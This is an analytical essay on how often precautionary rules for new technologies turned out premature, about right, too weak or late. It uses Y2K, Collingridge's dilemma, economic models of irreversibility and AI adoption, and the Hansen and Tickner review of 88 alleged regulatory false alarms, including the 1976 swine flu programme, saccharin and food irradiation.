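# How often precautionary rules for new technologies proved premature or too weak

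## What counts as a premature rule and what counts as a weak one

A precautionary rule is a binding or agreed restriction on a technology that people adopt before they have established how large its danger is. Governments write most such rules, though scientists have sometimes agreed on them among themselves. Some critics complain that these rules hold back useful inventions to prevent imaginary dangers. They usually cite Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Others complain that the rules come too late or require too little, and that people die in the meantime. Both sides can point to real cases, but counting how often each has been right requires first deciding what counts as an error.

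Precaution in this sense is mainly a matter of timing. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, describe the conventional contrast as regulating uncertain risks proactively versus waiting for evidence of harm. A precautionary rule need not be a ban or be made in ignorance. Wiener (2014) counts the US Clean Air Act as precautionary because regulators can act under it before harm occurs, but they do so with a great deal of evidence and with reviews every five years. A review date is any date or event of this kind, fixed in the rule itself, when the rule lapses or someone must reconsider it.

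### The verdicts

Once enough time has passed, a safety rule can earn one of four verdicts, or a fifth where the evidence runs out.

- Premature: the feared harm proved absent or small, or the rule was much stricter than the harm required.
- About right: the danger was real, and the rule removed much of it without being far stricter than necessary.
- Too weak: the rule was in force and failed to prevent much of the harm it was meant to stop.
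- Late: the authorities adopted the rule only after they had ignored credible warnings or after serious harm had occurred.
- Unsettled: the evidence does not allow a choice among the other four.

The categories overlap a little because a late rule may also be too weak. Two other terms describe dangers rather than rules. A false alarm is a suspected danger that was regulated before research showed, with high confidence, that it did not exist. Every false alarm involves a premature rule, but a rule can also be premature because it is far too strict for a real danger. Because the definition requires high confidence, researchers who reviewed 88 alleged false alarms had to determine whether each danger had been shown to be absent or had merely not been found yet. A missed hazard is a real danger that the authorities left unregulated, or barely regulated, despite early warnings. A tally of rules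 will leave out such cases because there is no rule to judge.

A strict rule can create or increase one danger while reducing another, and this countervailing risk is easy to overlook. To guard against mad cow disease, the United States restricted European blood, which Wiener estimates reduced the American blood supply by 6 to 8 per cent. A blood shortage can also kill people, so a rule that looks proportionate to the disease alone may look too strict once the shortage is considered.

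The rules for one technology can also deserve different verdicts for different dangers. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on why societies manage some technological dangers better than others, Parson judges that controls on accidents at civilian nuclear reactors have worked, and may even be stricter than perfect knowledge would justify, while the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of material to weapons lack controls of similar strength. Verdicts change over time as well. An exhaust standard that suits a country with a few thousand cars may be too weak once that country has millions.

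The verdict on a rule tends to be unsettled when the feared event was catastrophic and improbable. In the 1970s biologists paused some early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), assessed the danger, and went ahead under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed. Parson points out that this can be read as careful management or as a dangerous step that happened to end well, and that a low death toll is not enough to tell which reading is right. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 74 per cent chance of not happening in thirty years (0.99 to the thirtieth power), so thirty years without one are only modest evidence that the danger was never there.

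### Reasonable at the time, or needed in the event

A rule can turn out to be unnecessary even if its makers were right to adopt it on what they knew at the time. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and removes a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the precaution is sensible, but in nineteen cases out of twenty the loss would never have come and the money will look wasted. A regulator who adopted only precautions like this one would still make many premature rules. The verdicts therefore describe how rules turned out, not how good the decisions to adopt them were. To conclude from a high share of premature rules that their makers were too cautious, one would also need to know what the rules cost and how bad the harm might have been.

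The Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, illustrates the distinction. Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s companies and governments searched for the fault and repaired it. Much of this work was voluntary, although auditors pressed clients to do it before they would approve their accounts, so Y2K is at best loosely comparable to a precautionary rule. It is useful as an example because the danger had a known date and some people wrote down what they expected before it arrived.

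Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recounts the odds that Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, gave a university seminar in July 1998: perhaps a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than 48 hours, 15 per cent for lesser but still significant disruption, 60 per cent for damage arriving through business failures abroad, and 20 per cent for no measurable damage. Those odds justified a contingency plan. The university's departments then checked their systems. By December 1999, before the date change, Anderson could report that none of the bugs they had found would have seriously affected the university's operations if everyone had ignored them until January, and that most of the effort had been wasted. This does not make his earlier estimate foolish, because somebody had to check the systems to find out.

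In the United States, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended an estimated $100 billion of national spending on similar grounds: testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had made the risks of doing less seem too dire. But the committee also reported that the projected failure rate for embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, fell from 2–3 per cent around the start of 1999 to 0.001 per cent in the last quarter of that year. Precautions that were prudent in 1998 may therefore have been excessive by autumn 1999.

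The economist John Quiggin, a public sceptic before the event, goes further in *The Y2K scare* (2004), arguing that evidence from early 1999 already favoured fixing most systems only after they failed. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of all Y2K failures to occur during 1999. No critical system reportedly failed that year, so Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000 either, even without further repairs. This inference seems to me weaker than it looks, because repair teams were working on the most important systems during 1999.

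### Why a rule that works can look unnecessary

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and relief soon gave way to derision, according to TIME. But a repaired fault looks the same from outside as one that never existed. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the rule or with a different one, which nobody can observe directly.

The Y2K case offers two substitutes for it, which support different conclusions. The first is the results of engineers' tests. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that a Swedish nuclear plant's computers shut down the reactor when the date change was simulated, that BP Exploration found a fault in all its offshore oil platforms, and that about 1.3 million of Visa's card-swipe machines, or 10 per cent, would have failed. When Chrysler set a plant's clocks forward in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out. Serious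 faults could still be rare. Thomas also reports that the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three, though any one of those could have stopped a production line. Thomas had led international Y2K services for a large consultancy, so he was not a neutral witness, but the failures he describes are specific and the organisations are named.

The other substitute is the experience of those who did little. Quiggin observes that Italy started late and much of Eastern Europe hardly started, and that neither suffered much. But these countries are a contaminated control group. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that suppliers had sent software patches all over the world, so other people's work protected the unprepared too. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem adds that late starters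 did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders had realised, and that 32 countries officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had reported many.

This objection largely doesn't apply to Anderson's survey, because he looked separately at the systems that had no patch and found a workaround for each. I therefore think the effort was about right for large organisations whose critical systems depended on dates, and premature for most small ones. It is unclear whether the world needed to spend the $300 billion to $500 billion that Thomas estimates, and it will probably remain so, because nobody carried out a serious evaluation, as Quiggin complained in *Y2K* twenty-five years later.

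Prevention is even harder to appreciate because its costs are easier to count than its benefits. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) notes that the costs of preventive action are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, whereas the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and slower to arrive. A company has a record of what it spent on a safety measure but not of the accidents the measure prevented.

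### Collingridge's dilemma

A regulator who acts early runs a greater risk of making a premature rule, while one who waits runs a greater risk of making a late rule, or a weak one that its opponents have bargained down. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in 1980. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Parson explains that many effects appear only when firms deploy a technology widely and people adjust their lives to it, and by then it has owners, workers and customers who want it to continue.

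This is only a tendency. A new technology can do harm in a familiar way. Scientists already understand how the pollutants from a new engine behave, for example, so regulators can know a good deal early. Knowledge was poor in aviation and nuclear power, but strict control was feasible because a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. Parson finds the worst delays where scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were in wide use before chemists worked out in the 1970s that they deplete the ozone layer.

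Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless. The remedies that Genus and Stirling draw from his work include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. A review date is a modest way to make a rule easier to correct. The dilemma has recently returned in debates about artificial intelligence. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes governments as having to choose between under-regulating, which may expose citizens to risk, and over-regulating, which may limit innovation or drive it elsewhere.

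### Base rates and reference classes

If new rules face this dilemma, it would help to know how earlier ones fared. A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that ended in a given way, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. I suspect most disputes about the record of precaution are about which past cases to count in the reference class.

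An invented country has 100 safety rules. Of these, 25 were premature (all because the danger proved absent or small), 35 were about right, 10 were too weak, 20 were late and 10 are unsettled. The country also has 40 missed hazards, for which it never made a proper rule. Four researchers want to measure how often its government erred.

| Cases the researcher collects | Number | Premature | Too weak, late or missed |
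|---|---|---|---|
| All the rules | 100 | 25 (25%) | 30 (30%) |
| Rules that people remember as absurd | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Rules on dangers now notorious for their victims | 30 | 0 (0%) | 26 (87%) |
| All the rules and all the missed hazards | 140 | 25 (18%) | 70 (50%) |

All four counts are correct. The second started from rules that had been ridiculed, so it found excessive ones. The third started from victims, so it could not have included a premature rule, because a danger that proved absent has no victims. It also missed most successful rules, since they kept the number of victims down. A random draw from the full list avoids these biases, but its results vary by chance. Twenty rules picked at random would usually include anywhere from two to eight premature ones.

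Real collections have the same problem. The European Environment Agency built its volume from radiation, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons and eleven other well-known hazards. These cases are a sound way to learn why warnings go unheeded (the first clear one about asbestos dates from 1898), but they can't show how often warnings are right. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* used a better method. Earlier comparisons had relied on a few prominent cases, so it listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one from 1970 to 2004. It found no significant difference in average precaution over those risks and years. But it measured only relative strictness. Judging whether the strictness was needed would require a close look at each case.

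### What to ask of each case

A verdict on any particular rule depends on the answers to six questions.

1. What did people fear? A rule against one danger may do nothing about another, so the verdict has to name the danger.
2. What did they know when they made the rule, and what could they have found out cheaply? This decides whether the rule was reasonable, whatever happened later.
3. What did the rule require, and of whom? A duty to report and a ban both count as precautionary rules, and they differ enormously in what they cost if the danger proves small.
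4. What happened afterwards, including any countervailing risk?
5. What would have happened without the rule, or with a milder or stricter one? Places that did without it are the usual evidence, provided that they did not borrow its protection.
6. How long did correction take? A premature rule that lapses after two years and one that survives for thirty each count once in a tally, and so do a weak rule that regulators tighten within months and one that they leave alone until the next disaster.

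## Economic models of when to regulate an uncertain danger

The simplest economic test for a precautionary rule compares expected costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a restriction would avert if it is, and C the cost of the restriction. A regulator should restrict when

p × H > C.

The break-even probability is C/H, where C is the cost of a restriction and H is the harm it would avert. If a restriction costs $10 million and would avert $40 million of harm, it is worth adopting when the chance of harm is above 25 per cent. H excludes harm that would occur despite the rule, so if half the users evade a ban, H falls by about half. C includes the benefits people give up and any countervailing risk.

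Under this test, the regulator decides once, using today's knowledge. In practice, regulators can often change their decisions and usually know more later, and both facts can reverse the test's result.

### A two-period example

Suppose factories could switch to a new solvent that would bring $10 million of benefits in each of two periods. The solvent has a 20 per cent chance of being toxic. If it is, it still brings the benefits but also does $40 million of damage in every period of use. The regulator cares only about expected money and does not discount the future. The solvent's expected net benefit over a single period is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = $2 million, so the expected-cost test favours permitting it.

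Now suppose toxicologists are running an animal study that will show by the end of the first period whether the solvent is toxic, whatever the factories do. If the factories can easily go back to the old solvent, permission brings an expected $2 million in the first period. In the second, it brings $10 million if the solvent is safe and nothing if it is toxic, because the factories switch back. The expected gain in the second period is therefore $8 million, which makes the total $10 million. A regulator who restricts the solvent until the study is finished gets only the $8 million, so permission is better.

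Next, suppose that factories cannot switch back once they have converted. If the solvent is toxic, they keep using it in the second period at a net loss of $30 million. The chance of this is 20 per cent, so it lowers the expected value of permission by $6 million, to $4 million. Waiting is still worth $8 million and is now the better choice, although the probability of harm and the damage per period have not changed.

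In the final case, the factories are still locked in, but there is no animal study, so only illness among exposed workers can reveal whether the solvent is toxic. A regulator who restricts the solvent for one period now learns nothing, faces the same gamble in the second period, and can expect only $2 million. Permitting it is still worth $4 million, so permission is again the better choice.

| Can factories switch back? | What reveals the truth | Permit now | Restrict first | Better choice |
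|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Time | $10m | $8m | Permit |
| No | Time | $4m | $8m | Restrict |
| No | Use | $4m | $2m | Permit |

In the last row, permission is the better choice because the regulator learns nothing by waiting. Use reveals whether there is harm, but too late to help factories that have already converted, so the information has value only if the regulator limits early use. If one factory in ten converts and that is enough to settle the question, the expected value rises to $7.6 million, nearly as much as with the animal study. But if converting one factory in ten gives only a one-in-ten chance of detecting the harm, and detection improves in proportion to use, a pilot that small is a poor policy. The best plan is then to convert two-thirds of the factories, which is worth only about $4.7 million.

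### The value of keeping an option open

The middle row illustrates what economists call the irreversibility effect. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for the development of natural land, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. If a decision cannot be undone and new information is coming, a decision-maker who ignores that information will undervalue waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument and call the missing amount quasi-option value. It works like a tax on the irreversible choice. In the solvent example, a regulator who ignored the animal study would value waiting at $2 million, when it is worth $8 million. The quasi-option value is the $6 million difference, which is enough to turn a narrow preference for permission into a clear preference for waiting.

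In their algebra, the $8 million that the regulator expects from a safe solvent in the second period cancels out, because it is available whether or not the factories convert early. The decision therefore depends on comparing the first-period gain of $2 million with the expected locked-in loss of $6 million. If the first-period gain had been $7 million, permission would have been right despite the irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers the value of an action, not that irreversible actions should be forbidden.

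Restrictions can be irreversible too. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that policy costs may be as hard to recover as environmental losses, because some equipment, such as fishing fleets, has only one use. Similarly, the economist Charles Kolstad argued that a society that builds pollution-control equipment and then learns that the damage is low cannot get its money back at once. A ban may also close firms and scatter the people who know how to make the product. If restricting the solvent for one period destroyed more than half of its later value, waiting would be worth less than $4 million, and the regulator in the middle row should permit the solvent after all.

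The same arithmetic applies when regulators may not act on what they learn. If the regulator has less than an even chance of lifting the restriction after the study shows that the solvent is safe, permission is again better than waiting. In the first row, permission wins because the factories switch back as soon as they learn of the harm. But if the chance that the regulator can make them switch back is below two-thirds, waiting is better. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that the chance will often be this low, so whether a harm is reversible depends partly on politics.

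### Whether better science to come justifies more caution now

The solvent's regulator was indifferent to risk, but most people are not. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether a society that dislikes risk should be more cautious today because it expects to know more tomorrow. They compared how much two such societies should consume now of a possibly toxic substance whose harm depends on the accumulated amount, as with carbon dioxide. One society expects research to narrow the uncertainty, and the other expects to learn nothing.

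There are two opposing effects. The society that expects to learn can fit its later consumption to the truth. This makes it better off on average, and so more willing to consume today. But its later exposure will now swing with the news, and people who save against an uncertain future will respond by consuming less today. Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect wins only if

P > 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

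Here v is the utility of future consumption. A is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike a gamble, and P is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. Economists most often use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, for which A equals γ/x and P equals (γ + 1)/x at consumption x. The condition then reduces to γ < 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so they do not establish whether the condition holds.

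In their simulations with γ = 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not remove the accumulated stock. With γ = 1, a common assumption in climate models, better information changed first-period consumption only when the stock could not be removed. With γ = 2 and a stock that could be removed, better information raised consumption. The condition P > 2A is reliable only for certain utility functions or for simple risks, such as those with two possible outcomes.

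The prospect of better science is thus a weak argument for early restriction on its own, but a much stronger one when the harm cannot be undone. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that this irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### Models of AI adoption

Several economists have recently applied these ideas to artificial intelligence, and they disagree about whether to slow its adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability. Society learns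 about the danger as years pass without a disaster, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

Under these assumptions, adoption should start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and speed up as confidence grows. The numerical example assumes a 20 per cent initial chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the adopting sectors would then be stuck with the technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if output under the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

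In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth also enlarges the damage from a disaster, while most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a delay loses little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4 per cent in the example. Optimal adoption falls towards zero as growth approaches that limit, which helps to explain why adoption takes so long in the 3.8 per cent case.

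The long delays also depend heavily on slow learning. If it took 5 years on average, instead of 20, to discover that a technology is disastrous, the same equations would give full adoption after about 21 years in the slower-growth case. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions, and the figures are better read as an illustration of how the parts of the model interact than as a timetable for adoption.

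Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model that resembles the solvent example but assumes that a harm can be discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt faster than it would if it could not learn, and even a pessimist may want to go ahead. Suppose that use of the solvent can be reversed, that only use can reveal whether it is toxic, and that the chance of toxicity is 30 per cent. Permission fails the expected-cost test because it loses an expected $2 million in the first period, but it brings an expected $7 million in the second, for a net gain of $5 million. A regulator who restricts the solvent never learns enough to permit it and gains nothing. Permission remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches 40 per cent, compared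 with 25 per cent under the expected-cost test.

If adoption is irreversible, whether the chance to learn should slow it depends on the planner's initial beliefs. A planner who expects the benefits to exceed the damage should adopt more slowly than if no learning were possible, while one who expects the opposite may still want some adoption to find out. When Gans instead assumes that people can learn without adoption, which he calls lab learning, the case for delaying irreversible adoption returns. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can in fact discover the harms of AI without using it widely.

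Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without adopting it widely. Gans replies, in effect, that laboratory tests suit drugs and building materials better than technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. For example, a test might show that generative AI makes school assessment harder but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction for oil off the California coast. Exploratory wells may be the only way to find out how much oil is there, but biologists can study what drilling would endanger without any drilling. They thought environmental harms could usually be studied in advance. Some of AI's harms can probably be studied before wide use and others only through use, which would justify early limits on some uses and early trials of others.

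Even when a technology's harms can be learned only through use, that use can be limited. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that harms appear while people can still contain them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, reach a related policy out of concern that the regulator does not know what the developer has privately learned. The rule they find does best in the worst case lets the developer experiment up to a hard quota, with no extra tax for each further step. Below the quota, a developer who receives bad news has a strong incentive to stop. The quota guards against a developer who sees no disaster and becomes just confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

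Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows for learning both over time and through use. The best worst-case policy is then a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would still want to follow later without having promised to. The result assumes that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand, so a developer who stays below the cap probably has a good reason. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and adjust the cap promptly, which would be difficult for most agencies.

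### When early rules should pay

Early rules should be worthwhile most often where people cannot stop a harm once they recognise it, including when it spreads while evidence accumulates. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare harms that spread this way to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before anyone knows much about the disease and may achieve little later.

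An early restriction should also do better where laboratory tests, small trials or experience abroad will soon reduce the uncertainty. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* supports this with another two-period model, in which precaution is more often justified when research is more effective at reducing uncertainty. Where only widespread use can reveal the danger, regulators may know no more when a restriction ends than when it began.

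The rule should be easy to reverse. A limit on scale that leaves firms and skills intact should do better than a ban that disperses them, and a review date should help if someone uses it to reconsider the rule. Early rules should also matter more where developers bear little of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bore all of it would delay adoption for as long as was best for society, even without a rule. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) likewise find that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage AI's risks in the way that is best for society.

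Regulators could have judged most of these features, at least roughly, when they made a rule, so past cases offer a test of whether the features distinguish good early rules from bad ones.

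## Counts of false alarms and ignored warnings

Past cases can test these predictions only if they are representative, and most collections of cases are not. No researcher seems to have taken a full list of safety rules and judged each one. The closest sources to a base rate are a review of alleged false alarms, a tally of old health warnings, the European Environment Agency's two volumes on ignored warnings, and a comparison of Europe and the United States across a random sample of risks. They give very different impressions of how often precaution goes wrong, mostly because they draw their cases from different lists.

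### Eighty-eight accusations

While preparing its 2001 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner later collected 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four as real in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner presented the same cases in the Agency's second volume in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and explained how they had judged them.

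They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A handful of books supplied most of the cases. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* is a source for 28 of the 88 cases. It covers scares rather than rules, beginning with one over cranberries in 1959.

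Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if the suspected danger had led to regulation and there was later "high confidence" that the danger did not exist. A ban, a restriction or a compulsory label counted as regulation, but a decision to do more research did not. "High confidence" comes from a scale devised for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which it means 67 to 95 per cent. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national ones, and searched journals only where neither existed. If expert panels disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually rejected the claim of a false alarm, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

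Adding up their case-by-case list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Reason for placing a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | 32 | The hazard, the exposure or the evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | There is both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Never regulated | 11 | Someone raised an alarm but no regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
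| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The accuser considered one harm and overlooked another | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one danger could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Saccharin |

In this table, a risk is "real" if the danger existed, even if the rule against it was disproportionate. Critics had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 federal assessment found no known damage to most forests but did find harm to some highly sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. That harm was enough to classify acid rain as a real risk, regardless of what the controls cost.

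The other labels also need careful reading. The never-regulated group includes a real danger, asbestos in hair dryers, as well as the MMR vaccine. Nuclear power is among the narrowly defined risks because its defenders had considered accidents and leaks but not radioactive waste. The nitrite case looks like a success. Nitrites prevent botulism but can form carcinogens in the body, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of intensive monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these carcinogens, with no loss of protection against botulism.

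### The four accepted false alarms

The most expensive of the four on record began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as experts knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that one was due. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population.

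One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. By some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break in the meeting, because distribution would take too long. Two small studies then suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. In one of the studies, English researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms.

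The swine flu epidemic feared in 1976 did not come. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December. By then it had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. One in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people had developed the disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

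The federal health department spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent an estimated $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that the lawsuits cost about $100 million including legal and administrative expenses. The total was roughly $224 million, not counting the deaths and injuries.

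Even so, they doubt that the decision was an over-reaction given what scientists knew. The expected-cost test partly supports them. The milder of the two previous pandemics, in 1968, had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the original budget would have been worth spending at any chance of a pandemic above 7 per cent, even if the deaths counted only for their economic cost. But the test does not justify rejecting the stockpile, which might have kept much of the benefit and would have avoided most of the injuries.

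In 1977 the United States required a warning label on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research indicated that the mechanism behind the rats' cancer does not operate in people, and the government eventually dropped the label. Regulators could not have known this in 1977, and the label was a mild precaution that left saccharin on sale.

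Regulators took longer to correct their restrictions on food irradiation, which kills insects and bacteria with radiation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found adverse effects, such as fewer surviving offspring, in animals that had eaten irradiated food. In 1981 a World Health Organization review found that food irradiated at up to a specified dose was safe to eat, and in 1983 the FDA allowed irradiation of spices. Approval for fruit, vegetables and meat came later. Nobody has fully estimated the losses from the delay. The Department of Agriculture calculated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, but many consumers did not want irradiated food, so earlier approval would probably have saved less.

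The last case was Southern corn leaf blight, a disease that had badly damaged the American corn crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and decided in 1971 that farmers should plant more corn. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Strictly, only two of these four cases are false alarms about precautionary rules. Saccharin and irradiation were suspected of a harm that research later ruled out. In the influenza and blight cases, officials feared a natural outbreak that could have been severe but wasn't, and they responded with vaccination and extra planting, neither of which restricts a technology. The total of 88 accusations would also shrink if natural hazards such as radon gas were excluded. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, which happened with influenza, but irradiation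 took fifteen years.

### How far the figure can move

Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases (4.5 per cent) and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. The percentage depends heavily on how one classifies the cases that are neither confirmed nor refuted.

| Treatment of the cases | False alarms | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88, as published | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
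| Leave out the never-regulated alarms | 4 | 77 | 5.2% |
| Leave out the unsettled cases too | 4 | 45 | 8.9% |
| Keep the unsettled cases and suppose half are false | 20 | 77 | 26% |
| Keep the unsettled cases and suppose all are false | 36 | 77 | 47% |

The count should exclude alarms that never led to regulation, because they cannot be cases of over-regulation. Excluding them barely changes the result, but counting all the unsettled cases as false alarms can multiply it by nine. That would certainly count too many, because the unsettled cases include mad cow disease and its human form, which killed people and which the Agency's own 2001 volume treats as an ignored warning. Leaving out all the unsettled cases would count too few, because a danger that is 60 per cent likely to be absent falls short of the 67 per cent threshold. Ten such cases would add nothing to the published count, although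 about six of the dangers would not exist.

Absence of harm is also hard to establish. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Researchers who count a false alarm only when they are highly confident that there was no harm will find few, almost regardless of how many there are.

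An older count used a less demanding standard and gave a much higher figure. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, all listed in a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. With about thirty years of further evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) false alarms, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book on the study. If the 31 were a random sample from a larger population of warnings, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be between 26 and 59 per cent.

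An advantage of Mazur's list is that somebody else had chosen the cases long before the final verdicts. But the cases are warnings, not rules, and a warning that regulators sensibly ignored counts against the people who gave it. The two studies also disagree about the same evidence. Mazur counts the cranberry scare, over a herbicide suspected of causing cancer, as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner treat it as unsettled.

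A more basic problem with the 4.5 per cent figure is that all 88 cases were rules that critics had alleged were false alarms. It therefore measures how often those allegations were right, not how often precautionary rules in general were false alarms. The general rate could be lower or higher. Critics presumably choose what they think are their best examples, so false alarms may be rarer among ordinary rules. But critics also write about famous controversies, and may overlook needless rules on obscure industrial processes.

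The definition also leaves out rules that are too strict for a real danger, though these are premature too. In *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a talk at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, Greiner (2023) quotes a wider definition by the philosopher Carl Cranor that includes substances regulated "too stringently" for the harm they cause. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, gives a possible example in an article on the Cambridge Network site. Asbestos dust kills, but some old ceiling coatings contain very little asbestos, and householders must dispose of them the same way as the most hazardous kind. It would take some work to establish whether that rule is excessive. Even if it were, it could not count under the two conditions, however expensive it proved, because asbestos is dangerous.

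### The critics and the reply

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. He said it sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and sometimes treated a disputed statistical association as a known cause. He added that it called one risk real because a company had contaminated its own product, presumably a reference to the benzene in Perrier water. The study set a numerical confidence threshold for false alarms but not for real risks. If Cox is right about seven of the 28 risks it labelled real, and those seven move to the unsettled group, the highest possible share of false alarms rises from 47 to 56 per cent.

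The Scientific Alliance objected that the researchers' 67 per cent bar was a subjective judgement and that they had called genetically modified crops unsettled without good reason. It also wrongly complained that they had put the MMR vaccine in the unsettled group. They had placed it among the never-regulated alarms and reported that large studies found no link with autism.

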